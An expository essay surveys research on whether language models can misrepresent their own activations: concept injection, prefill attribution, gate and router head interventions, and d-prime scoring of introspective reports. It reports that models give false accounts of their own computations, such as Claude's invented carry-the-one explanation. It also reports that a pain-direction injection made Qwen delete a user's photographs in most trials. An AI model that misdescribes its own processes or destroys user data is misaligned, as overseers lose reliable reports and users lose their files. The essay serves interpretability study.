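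Her preference for linear probes helps here because √2 × z is a linear function of the vector and the actual length isn't. It would not help with a reader whose own code was non-linear. If we added inaccurate states to the training data and labelled them with their actual lengths, training would favour a probe that measures the vector over one that finds the claim we are looking for.

Ordinary properties have a milder version of the problem, because information about the input can be lost in computing h, whereas information about h can't be lost from h itself. An activation usually preserves nearly everything about the input, so a powerful probe may compute that "waltzes" is a noun regardless of how the decoder uses the activation.

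The reader's behaviour is a better guide to the claimed length. If a vector of length 7.81 goes in and one of length 0.92 comes out, the reader must have divided by about 8.49. We can then change z and check that the divisor changes with it. In a real network we wouldn't know in advance that the reader divides, and finding that out would take most of the effort.

### When a network changes the fact to fit the claim

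Another way to correct the vector (3, 4, 6) is to leave z alone and enlarge the other two numbers. The vector (3.6, 4.8, 6) has a length of 8.49, which is the length that z already represented.

Training can produce this kind of agreement. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or film reviews and, at the same time, to predict some of their own internal activations. The loss that training tried to reduce was:

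loss = w₁ × classification loss + (w₂/n) × (predicted activations − actual activations)²

Here n is the number of activations predicted, and w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each task. Both the predictions and the actual activations depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

Self-prediction made the networks simpler. The weights in the final layer were less spread out, and a more theoretical measure of complexity generally fell as well. On handwritten digits, both effects tended to grow as w₂ increased. Accuracy on the digits hardly changed in most cases, but the smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly when w₂ was large. Premakumar and colleagues conclude that a network learns to model itself partly by becoming easier to model.

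They measured the networks' complexity, but not how much of the agreement came from better predictions and how much from changed activations. Still, we would expect simpler networks if the activations had changed. In the extreme case, a network's hidden activations would all be zero and it would predict zeros. It would be perfectly accurate about itself but useless at everything else, and only the classification task prevents training from producing such a network.

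A prediction can be true even if making it helped bring about the outcome, as when someone says they will be home by six and then hurries to make it so. But this matters for a test of misrepresentation, because an intervention could improve accuracy by changing the predicted fact. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes later work in which a network instead learns to predict what would happen if someone altered part of its structure. An experimenter can check these predictions by making the alteration.

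### What to hold fixed

In a case like BERT's, a correct intervention has to keep everything except the representation of Z the same. That isn't possible for v. These are four ways to intervene on (3, 4, 6):

| Intervention | New vector | Claimed length | Actual length | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the claim to the old actual length | (3, 4, 5.52) | 7.81 | 7.45 | 0.95 |
| Do the same, and enlarge the other numbers to keep the actual length | (3.31, 4.42, 5.52) | 7.81 | 7.81 | 1.00 |
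| Keep the claim, and enlarge the other numbers to match it | (3.6, 4.8, 6) | 8.49 | 8.49 | 1.00 |
| Keep the other numbers, and find the claim that comes out true | (3, 4, 5) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 1.00 |

The last three all give an output of length 1, so we can't tell from the output alone which of them is a correction. The third clearly isn't, because it leaves the claim unchanged. The second comes closest to Harding's idea, since it corrects the claim and keeps the fact. But it changes the 3 and the 4, which violates the control condition if those numbers represent something about the input.

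The fourth seems the best choice because it changes only the number that makes the claim. The vector's actual length changes too, since that number is part of the vector. A strict reading of the control condition might still forbid this by counting the actual length as another property that should stay the same. But if the 3 and the 4 are fixed, z can't change without changing the length.

In a related debate about causation, some philosophers argue that a higher-level property can't cause anything, because the lower-level properties that determine it already cause all its supposed effects. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what we should control for. If one thing determines another, it makes little sense to demand that we change the first while holding the second fixed. But the intervention then changes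 both the claim and the fact, and we have to keep track of both changes.

We can adapt Harding's condition accordingly. Let p(h) be the truth about the state before the intervention and p(a(h)) the truth about it afterwards. An intervention corrects a self-directed state only if, for every suitable probe g,

D(p(a(h)) ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p(h) ‖ g(h))

In words, the new claim must fit the new fact better than the old claim fitted the old fact. For the reasons given above, the probes here have to track the reader's claimed value. The intervention must also change only the part of the state that makes the claim, which rules out the third row of the table. It must not change how the reader decodes that part, because otherwise we could "correct" (3, 4, 6) by making the reader multiply z by 1.30 instead of 1.41.

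A single substitution may fail this condition. For example, changing "thirty" to "twenty-eight" in the sentence about its own letters fails it. The experimenter should then look for a value that makes the claim true. If none exists, as when the reader treats z itself as the length, the best correction only reduces the error.

When the claim is not part of what it describes, p(a(h)) equals p(h) and the condition reduces to Harding's, which is a practical reason to begin with such cases. An experimenter could look for a part of the state that reports on another part, change the report, and measure the other part to confirm that it hasn't changed.

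Changing the report by the same amount in the wrong direction would also help. Changing z in (3, 4, z) from 6 to 5 raises the original reader's output from 0.92 to 1, while changing it from 6 to 7 lowers the output to 0.87. If changing z in either direction improved the output, the intervention would be doing something other than correcting a claim about length.

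## Making a model wrong about its own activations

An experimenter who can correct how a state represents itself can also make that representation false. In the state (6, 2, 6), the first number is the strength of the ocean pattern, and the third correctly represents that strength. We could make the representation wrong by either lowering the first number to 4 or raising the third to 9. We could also cause the network to misrepresent where the pattern came from, by adding the pattern ourselves while the user writes about tax.

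Researchers have done something like each of these to real language models. A real model has no labelled third number, so the claim is usually the model's answer to a question about its own activations, or a signal inside the network that helps determine that answer.

### Changing the activations and leaving the answer

Language models say false things about themselves for many reasons, and most of those reasons have little to do with their activations. Lindsey sets four criteria for an answer that does report on an internal state:

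- *Accuracy*: the answer describes the state correctly.
- *Grounding*: the answer depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different answer. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the network. A model that notices it has written three sentences about the sea, and infers that someone injected an ocean vector, is only reading its own output, as anyone else could.
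- *Metacognitive representation*: the answer comes from an internal representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", and not just from an urge to say "love".

Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the last of these. The model has to say whether it notices an injected thought, and an urge to say "love" doesn't by itself make it answer "yes".

To find misrepresentation, a researcher needs an answer that fails the first criterion but meets the rest. A false answer that would have been the same whatever the activations were is not evidence that anything inside the network was wrong.

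Concept injection changes a model's activations, and even in the best conditions Claude Opus 4.1's answer failed to reflect the change about four times in five. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" in one example, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Nothing else in the conversation concerned the sea, so the vector had plainly affected the output, yet the model gave the same denial it gives when nothing has been injected. On another trial the model began to deny the injection, wrote "amphitheaters", and then changed its answer to yes. This fails the internality criterion because the model recognized the injection only after writing the word.

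The false denial about the ocean may be only a stock reply. Opus 4.1 never reported an injection on control trials, so "no" is clearly its default answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens inside a model when it gives such a denial. They added a concept vector to the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The only trace of the injection was in the *key–value cache*, which stores what later positions can read from earlier ones. The wording of the first exchange was fixed, so the model couldn't infer the answer from the text.

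By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the vectors at intermediate layers (a technique called the *logit lens*), they found a strong "yes" signal around layers 58 to 62 of 64 on runs with an injection. The signal dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

The experiment shows that a model can give a false answer after a state from which the truth was easy to extract, so the error may arise in the last few layers. It does not establish that the model knew about the injection and denied it. The state at layer 60 goes next to layer 61, not to the output layer, so decoding it with the output layer can mislead, as we saw with probes. The final layers may use the same numbers for something else. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training might have taught the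 model not to claim unusual abilities, among other explanations, but they test none of these.

The probability of "yes" after an injection also rose sharply, to 39.9 per cent, when the prompt included an explanation of how transformers carry information forward, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Without an injection, it was 0.8 per cent. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect under the same question. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, however, the explanation reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

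One version of the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights to favour a concept, and asked whether the model detected this. With the same explanatory document, Qwen separated injection runs from clean runs with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent when the prompt described the injection truthfully. So the model often answered that it detected retraining that had not happened. These answers depended on the activations and were still false, which is closer to what we are looking for than a default "no". But the idea of retraining came from the prompt.

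### Changing the answer and leaving the activations

To change a model's claim about its activations without changing the activations it describes, an experimenter has to know where in the network the claim forms. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task simple enough to find out. Their prompt lists ten words, labelled 0 to 9, and says that a researcher may have altered the model's internal state at one of them. The model must answer with that word's label, or with "none" if it detects no change. The researchers add a concept vector to the state at one of the words on injection runs and add nothing on clean runs, using identical text for both.

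They compare the scores the model gives to the eleven permitted answers at the first output position, before it writes anything. This satisfies internality and avoids the need to interpret a rambling reply.

Each model's average accuracy was far above the 10 per cent expected from naming positions at random, but accuracy varied widely. Gemma found the altered word 84 per cent of the time when the labels were digits in order, but 39 per cent when they were number words in shuffled order. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13 per cent of clean prompts. Zou and colleagues tested each model on concepts that it had located well in earlier trials, so these results come from favourable cases.

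Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. An attention module contains many *heads*, each of which reads information from selected earlier positions. Most heads mattered little for this task. In the middle layers, they found groups of 32 heads, about 3 or 4 per cent of each model's total, that influence whether the model reports a change. They call these *gate heads*. In a later layer, one or two *router heads* influence which word the model names. Router heads locate the altered word by attending to the token just after it.

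The researchers could now produce each of the three kinds of error on purpose.

To cause a false alarm, the researchers started with a clean run and replaced the gate heads' outputs with their outputs from an injection run. The model then often named a word, although the state at every word was unchanged from the clean run.

To cause a miss, they injected a vector but set the gate heads to their values from a clean run. The model then mostly answered "none".

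To produce a wrong identification, they injected a vector at one word and forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word. The model detected a real change but misidentified its location.

| Procedure | What the table counts | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, nothing else changed | Names the altered word | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Clean run, nothing else changed | Answers "none" | 89% | 63% | 88% |
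| Clean run, gate heads set as if after an injection | Names some word (false alarm) | 42%, up from 11% | 69%, up from 37% | 63%, up from 12% |
| Injection, gate heads set as in a clean run | Answers "none" (miss) | 82%, up from 38% | 61%, up from 25% | 81%, up from 24% |
| Injection, router heads redirected | Names the word they now point to (wrong identification) | 63% | 70% | 36% |

Redirection was least effective on Gemma, which in 28 per cent of those runs still named the word that had actually changed. Qwen did so in about 2 per cent and Llama in 4 per cent.

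Zou and colleagues also combined the two kinds of intervention. When they supplied router outputs from an injection run but kept the gate heads at their clean values, the models still answered "none" on 54 to 76 per cent of runs. So the network could contain information about where a change was and still fail to report that there was one. In another test, they modified a clean run by giving the gate heads values from an injection at one word and the router heads values from an injection at another. The models named the routers' word on roughly 40 per cent of runs and the gates' word on 3 to 5 per cent.

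These head outputs are the nearest thing in a real model to the third number in (6, 2, 9). Later layers use them to determine the answer, an experimenter can set them independently of the states at the ten words, and restoring the original outputs makes the answer correct again. By Harding's test, a redirected router output therefore seems to misrepresent where the change is. The change is in a state at another position and in an earlier layer, so this would be a case of one state misrepresenting another.

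The model's answers on the false-alarm runs are wrong even though the gate heads were altered, because the question was about the ten words. An answer of "6" means that a vector was added to the state at word 6, and none was.

### A word that somebody else wrote

Software that runs a language model usually lets a user write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues as though the words were its own. This is called *prefilling*. Lindsey used it to study how a model judges whether it meant to say something.

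The prompt gives the model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind. Lindsey prefills the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say it or said it by accident. Opus 4.1 typically answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

In the second version, Lindsey also injects the "bread" vector into the model's activations at the earlier sentence, before the prefilled word. The model then tends to accept the word as intentional, and often adds a story about why bread came to mind. In one example, it later withdrew the story as odd.

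Several controls make it unlikely that this is a general effect of interference. Injecting the vector for some other random word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, at the question about whether the model meant it. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to rule out that the injection had overwritten it. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the layer best for detecting injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way through, had little effect, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

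The obvious reading is that the model compares the word with a record of what it was about to say. Lindsey points out that the injected vector could plausibly be mistaken for such a record, because it came from activations in a context where the model was about to talk about the concept.

When the model says "I meant to say bread", it is wrong about having produced the word, because Lindsey typed it. That is a mistake about the history of the text. The model is right that its earlier activations already represented bread, since the injection put that representation there. But its story about how the sentence led it to think of bread is false, because the representation came from outside.

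So the comparison itself may work perfectly. Suppose a forger replaces the signature card in a bank's files, then cashes a bad cheque. The clerk correctly finds that the two signatures match, but is wrong about where the card came from. Similarly, the injection changes the record that the model uses, and reading that altered record correctly leads the model to misidentify the source of the word.

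The word "meant" is also open to doubt. If the injected vector would have made the model say "bread" without any prefilling, the model arguably did intend to say it, by the only standard of intention that applies here. In a related experiment with a similar prompt, models asked which word they were thinking about named the injected word well above chance. For Opus 4.1, though, this worked best at the later layer, so it doesn't show that the injection that changes the verdict would also have changed the word.

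### Repeating the experiment on other models

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) obtained a similar result in Llama 3.1 70B without adding any vectors. They used pairs of questions such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and the same request about haggis. The model answered the open question, then reported whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

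After the model had freely chosen a food, the researchers replaced the cached entries for the open question with those for the haggis question. The model then reported a prefill, although it had written the whole answer itself. This worked in all eight subject areas they tried, including sports, philosophers and inventions, though in some the timing of the replacement mattered.

They could also hide a real prefill. When they prefilled the answer to the open question with "Haggis is", the model normally classified it as prefilled. With the cached entries for the haggis question in place, it no longer did. Across five subject areas, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

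The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished the answer. In that case, the activations that produced the answer were normal, so nobody can say that the model had in some sense planned to write about haggis. The verdict was wrong about how the text came about. The comparison behind it again seems sound, because a stored question about haggis doesn't fit an answer about pizza.

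The effect doesn't always occur. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tried a version with pictures on Gemma 3 27B. They prefilled the answer to a question about the main object in an image and asked whether the model had intended it. The model accepted the right object 97 per cent of the time and rejected an unrelated one 99 per cent of the time. When they injected the unrelated object beforehand, the model accepted it in at most 1.3 per cent of trials. Perhaps the model checked the word against the picture, which was still available and which the injection hadn't changed. In Lindsey's task, the prompt contained nothing that determined which word should come to mind.

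Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than the models in Lindsey's study, also detects some prefills. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that it flagged 9 to 35 per cent of prefills that went against its usual preferences, and never flagged an untouched answer. They didn't inject anything into its activations, so their result doesn't show whether an injection would make it accept the prefilled words as its own.

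### Thoughts that the model reports as sights

Confusing an injected concept with an observed one is another mistake about source. Psychologists call the ability to tell what we perceived from what we imagined *reality monitoring*. The text models in Lindsey's study showed some of this ability. When "bread" was injected while they processed a sentence, they could often repeat the sentence word for word and also name bread as what they were thinking about.

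Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text, can distinguish an injected thought from an image. These models convert each image into a series of vectors (256 of them in Gemma 3 27B) and process them alongside the text. The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, and that the thought was separate from the image. They then asked it to name the main object it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and name the thought.

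When the image was plain grey and the researchers injected one of 150 concepts while the model was answering, Gemma named the concept as a thought rather than something seen in 35 per cent of trials. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported one only 3 times. When a different prompt asked for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept in about 3 per cent of trials. Four of the other five models did no better than this kind of baseline, and the fifth can't be compared because it didn't follow the baseline prompt.

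Gemma also reported seeing the concept in 23 per cent of trials, although the image contained nothing. These false sightings never occurred when the injected vector was one tenth as long as the activation it was added to, but they occurred in 51 per cent of trials when it was four tenths as long. At the original injection strength, removing the statement that thoughts are separate from the image from the prompt raised the rate from 23 to 65 per cent.

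When researchers injected vectors derived from pictures of an object into Gemma's vectors for an image, Gemma reported seeing the object in up to 62 per cent of trials and almost never reported an injection. When they injected random vectors of a suitable strength in the same place, Gemma reported an injected thought in up to 46 per cent of trials and saw nothing in particular. So Gemma could detect interference with the image vectors, but it treated the interference as a real object if the effect was similar.

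This is close to the invented case of the ocean pattern and the user who writes about tax, where the altered state was numerically identical to one with an ordinary cause. The injected pizza activations differ from those a photo of a pizza would produce, but they seem similar enough for later layers to use them in the same way.

The model also described injected objects as visible when the prompt didn't mention thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs while adding a vector for an absent object to the image positions. The captions mentioned that object 87 per cent of the time, but never when the researchers injected nothing, a random vector or a different concept. But when they asked directly whether the object was in the picture, the model answered yes only 12 to 19 per cent of the time, and unrelated vectors had a similar effect.

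A caption that puts pizzas in a photograph of a zebra is wrong about the photograph, and we can explain the error without supposing that anything in the model represents its own activations. A model that answers the three-part question by reporting a pizza and denying that there was an injection has made false claims about both the image and itself. The second mistake might follow from the first, since a model that takes the pizza to be in the picture has no reason to suspect an injection.

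The researchers found some evidence that a missing report can have different causes. When the prompt asked about the injection first, Gemma never reported one. They then added a vector at a later layer that pushed the model towards answering yes, and it named the right concept in 39 per cent of trials, so the information had evidently been available but unreported. With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's prompt, the same vector increased the number of yes answers, but the concept remained in the model's description of what it saw. In that case, the model seems to have attributed the injected concept to the image.

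### False content or no content?

All these experiments put a network into conditions that ordinary use would never produce. Someone could object that altering an activation this way leaves it without any content, so it can't misrepresent anything. Similarly, pushing a fuel gauge's needle past the end of the dial doesn't make the gauge misrepresent the tank as holding more than it can.

Some of the results fit this objection. At high injection strengths, Lindsey's models stopped answering the question and eventually produced garbled text. One model injected with "dust" reported a speck of dust, as if it could see one. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect. With them, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials and named words with no clear pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made the words up. Nobody can say what a random vector should have meant, so there is no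 claimed value to compare with the fact.

Zou and colleagues used especially strong injections. In the first few layers, they added vectors three to six times as long as the activations they altered. Because they considered only the eleven permitted answers, even a badly disrupted model would have received a score. The high accuracy shows that the models weren't simply broken, but it doesn't show that the altered state still represented its word.

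Other results count against the objection. At the strength Lindsey mostly used, Opus 4.1 remained coherent and was no more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. During an injection, Gemma 3 27B never changed a correct "no" to a "yes" in 100 factual questions. Its captions mentioned the particular object the researchers had injected, which is hard to explain if the injection had only destroyed content. A state can misrepresent only if the rest of the system keeps using it as it normally would, which apparently happened here.

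G. and Lindsey's experiment is the hardest one for the objector to explain away. Each set of cached entries came from an ordinary question that the model had processed without interference, so only their combination was artificial. The model could still read the entries normally, which is why they misled it.

Even so, it would be better to have errors that nobody induced, and the experiments themselves contain some. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues paraphrased their prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of the pictures of objects they showed it, although they had injected nothing. The thoughts it named were associations with the objects, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. These associations may well have been active in the network, in which case the model was right about what it was representing but wrong about how it got there.

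### Errors that nobody induced

The clearest case without tampering concerns what a model knows. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that track whether it recognises a person, film or other named thing. Strengthening the appropriate direction could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't. This experiment still tampered with the activations, but it showed that later layers use these signals.

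*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how such signals work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. When the model recognises a name, "known entity" features suppress them, and it answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he had no part in writing. The study's explanation is that recognising the name switched off the default refusal, even though the model had no suitable paper to recall.

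This looks much like a misrepresentation. A signal indicates that the model has the knowledge it needs when that knowledge is missing, and a later part of the network acts on the signal, with the expected bad result. Lindsey notes that the mechanism for judging whether an entity is known appears to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. What the signal indicates can therefore differ from what the model knows, which is necessary for the signal to be capable of error.

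Like the bacterium's magnets, the signal can be interpreted in more than one way. It was right about Karpathy if it means "this name is familiar", but wrong if it means "I can answer this". Millikan's approach favours the second reading, because suppressing a refusal helps only if the model has an answer to give. On either reading, the signal is about knowledge stored in the model's weights, so it is about the network but not about the activation pattern it belongs to.

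The same Anthropic study found a different kind of error in how Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its arithmetic. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network roughly estimated the sum while another worked out that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

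The description is false, and it concerns the model's own activations more directly than the mistake about Karpathy does. But it probably fails the grounding criterion, because the training text contains many explanations of how to carry a 1, and the model could produce one however it did the sum. To find a misrepresentation here, a researcher would have to identify an activation that later layers use as a record of the method. The false description alone doesn't show that such an activation exists.

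## Detecting the errors and deciding what they are errors about

A model that always answers "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought will never miss an injection, but it will raise a false alarm on every run without one. Its answers therefore carry no information about its activations. Researchers have to count both misses and false alarms to tell whether a model's answers depend on what happened inside the network.

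The *hit rate*, H, is the share of injection runs on which the model reports an injection, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of clean runs on which it reports one. Wrong identifications need a separate count. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also measures how well a model names the injected concept when the researchers prefill the "yes" and the model only has to supply the name.

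Accuracy alone can mislead, because a model that always reports an injection is right 90 per cent of the time if 90 out of 100 runs contain one. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, from before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, reported an injection on 42.3 per cent of clean runs and on 39.5 to 41.7 per cent of injection runs at all but the highest strength. Its reports on injection runs alone would therefore overstate its ability to detect them.

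### Calculating d-prime

The standard measure of how well someone tells two conditions apart is *d-prime*, written d′, which comes from research on perception. Imagine that each run gives the model some amount of evidence for an injection. The amount varies from run to run along a bell curve, and an injection shifts the whole curve upwards. The model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the two curves are equally wide, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

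d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations: 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1, 16 per cent about −1, and 97.7 per cent about 2. A model with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2, and a model with 97.7 per cent hits and 50 per cent false alarms has the same d′, 2 − 0 = 2. The second model answers yes more often, but it distinguishes the two kinds of run equally well.

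For the base version of Gemma, Φ⁻¹(F) is −0.19 and Φ⁻¹(H) is between −0.27 and −0.21, so d′ is between −0.07 and −0.02. This means the model can't distinguish injection runs from clean ones.

The assistant version of Gemma does better, with 10.8 per cent hits and no false alarms at a fairly low injection strength. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that hits rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent when the researchers removed a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests. These rates give a d′ of 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8.

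We can't be sure how large that improvement was. Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity, so we can calculate d′ for the original model only by assuming that its true false-alarm rate was slightly above zero. If the rate was 1 per cent, d′ was about 1.1, and removing refusals made the model much better at telling the runs apart. If it was 0.1 per cent, d′ was already about 1.85, and removing refusals only made the model more likely to answer yes. Deciding between these rates would take several hundred clean runs. The second possibility would fit the researchers' hypothesis that refusal training teaches models to deny having internal states and so suppresses reports of changes they can detect.

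### Where the ability comes from

The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released copies of the model from each stage of its training, so the researchers could see when it began to tell the runs apart. After the model was trained to imitate sample answers, its hit rate was 11.5 percentage points lower than its false-alarm rate. The developers then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer from each pair. After this stage, false alarms fell to about zero and the hit rate was 9.8 points higher than the false-alarm rate.

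The researchers repeated this step with 5,000 pairs and got a gap of 14.4 points. The gap almost vanished when they shuffled the preferences, and it was −13.5 points when they trained the model only to imitate the preferred answers. So the comparison between a better and a worse answer seems to matter. The subject of the answers doesn't seem to, because the model kept the ability when they removed any one subject area from the training pairs.

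The researchers found MLP features in Gemma, which they call *gate features*, that promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. These are different from the gate heads that Zou and colleagues found, which belong to attention modules. Very many weaker features respond to injections and suppress the gate features. When the researchers reset the most influential gate features to their values from a clean run, the hit rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The model's ability to name the concept when forced to do so fell much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

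Detecting and naming therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms. Gemma also detects injections best when they occur in the middle layers, but names the concept best when they occur in late layers. The naming result makes sense, since adding a "bread" vector shortly before the output makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has detected the injection.

### Models that guess "apple"

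In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models often detect that something has changed without identifying what. They injected 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among runs with a coherent answer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent at the best layer for detection, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer.

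When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 per cent. These guesses don't seem to depend on the injected concept. When Qwen is asked to name a word with no concept injected, it gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent.

Three further results support the separation between detecting an injection and naming its concept. Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, where it would normally have said "Ok". This raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection, and still produced no false alarms. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a later layer. Wrong guesses also appeared about 12 words into the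 answer, while correct ones took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. If a model says "bread" only because a continuing injection eventually pushes it to, the correct name is no better evidence of self-knowledge than a wrong one.

The study found no false alarms in 30 runs without an injection for Qwen or in 50 for Llama, but those results are consistent with true rates of up to about 9.5 and 6 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen absurd questions during injections. At one layer and strength where detection worked well, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its reported detections at that setting. At many other layers, it was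 as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

A model that wrongly names an injected concept "apple" makes a false statement about its activations, but this probably doesn't mean that one of its internal states misrepresents them. If the model falls back on a favourite word, no state need represent the injected concept as apple. The detection signal may be correct, and the error may arise only when the model has to name the concept.

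### Ruling out other routes to the right answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compares a model's reports with three controls. *Sham runs*, in which the model gets the same questions but nobody changes its activations, provide the false-alarm rate.

For the second control, Ferrara adds a random vector that disrupts the output as much as the real intervention does. Earlier studies had usually matched only the vectors' lengths. But a random vector of the same length tends to disrupt the output less, so a model that detected only the disruption could appear to recognise a particular change. The matching is difficult. It succeeded for one of the eight models, and for another the random vector disrupted the output about 40 per cent more than the intervention did. For the other six, Ferrara used random vectors of a standard length.

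The third control is a separate copy of the model that is given only the text. If a model writes three confused sentences and then reports that something is wrong, the copy might produce the same report from those sentences alone. The model's reports have to be more accurate than the copy's before they count as evidence that the model has any access to its own activations.

None of the eight models, which had up to 15 billion parameters, could reliably tell interventions from sham runs. In the largest set of trials, 11,216 pairs from two of the models, d′ was 0.004. Ferrara left out pairs with an answer that the scoring program couldn't read. Counting such answers as no detection would have changed d′ to −0.12.

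Two checks show that the test could have found an ability if there had been one. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report this kind of intervention, and it was right on all 100 intervention runs and all 100 sham runs (a d′ of 5.15, counting 100 per cent as 99.5 and 0 as 0.5 to avoid infinities). Probes also detected the interventions from the activations of the two most closely studied models with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy, and made no errors at the later layers tested. The activations therefore contained information about the interventions that the untrained models' answers didn't reflect.

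This result doesn't contradict the successes in larger models. Ferrara's models were much smaller, and the interventions included scaling or replacing activations during ordinary benchmark questions, not only adding a recognisable concept.

A similar problem affects tests in which models classify their own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups by a number computed from a model's activations. Given labelled examples, the model could assign new sentences to the right group. But a probe given only the input words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well. The model could therefore have classified its activations correctly using only the kind of sentence it was given.

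### Silence and falsehood

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction associated with pain in open models. In a later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected this direction into models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5 32B reported no change all 17,640 times.

The injection had nevertheless changed the model's activations and its choices. A probe on the activations just before the report could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 99.6 per cent accuracy. In a separate test, the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs without an injection, but it deleted them in 80 per cent of trials with the pain direction and 29 per cent with a sadness direction.

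So "nothing changed" was often false. But an answer that is the same on every run fails Lindsey's grounding criterion, so it gives no reason to think that any state in the network *represents* the activations as unchanged. It is like a fuel gauge painted on a dashboard with its needle at full. Such an answer and one caused by a false internal signal both count as misses in the scoring.

Getting the model to stop saying "nothing" doesn't necessarily help. Tagliabue and colleagues released an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that removes a model's tendency to deny having feelings. With the adapter and one wording of the question, Qwen2.5 7B reported noticing "a pattern with no emotional character" on 90 to 96 per cent of trials. It gave the same answer on sham runs, so one standard answer had replaced another.

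The activations may contain signs of a change that the words don't reveal. In the earlier study, Qwen2.5 7B never reported a change, but its stated confidence in its answer was lower after an intervention. If we pick one intervention run and one sham run at random, comparing the confidence in each would identify the intervention run 64.7 per cent of the time. The lower confidence could be a sign of self-monitoring, or the disturbance could simply have spread through the network and lowered the number the model wrote.

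Ferrara calls the second possibility *first-order leakage* and contrasts it with *second-order access*. In second-order access, one part of the network uses the state of another, so the report is caused by the change and also represents it. To separate the two, Ferrara proposes weakening the interventions until they no longer measurably affect the output. A model that still reported them could not be relying on damage to its output.

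Leakage can also produce correct answers. When Ferrara kept a strong pain injection active while Llama 3.1 8B answered, the model named pain in 37.8 per cent of its reports about itself. But it also named pain 38.3 per cent of the time when judging the tone of a neutral passage by someone else, so the injection was apparently making it find pain in whatever it judged.

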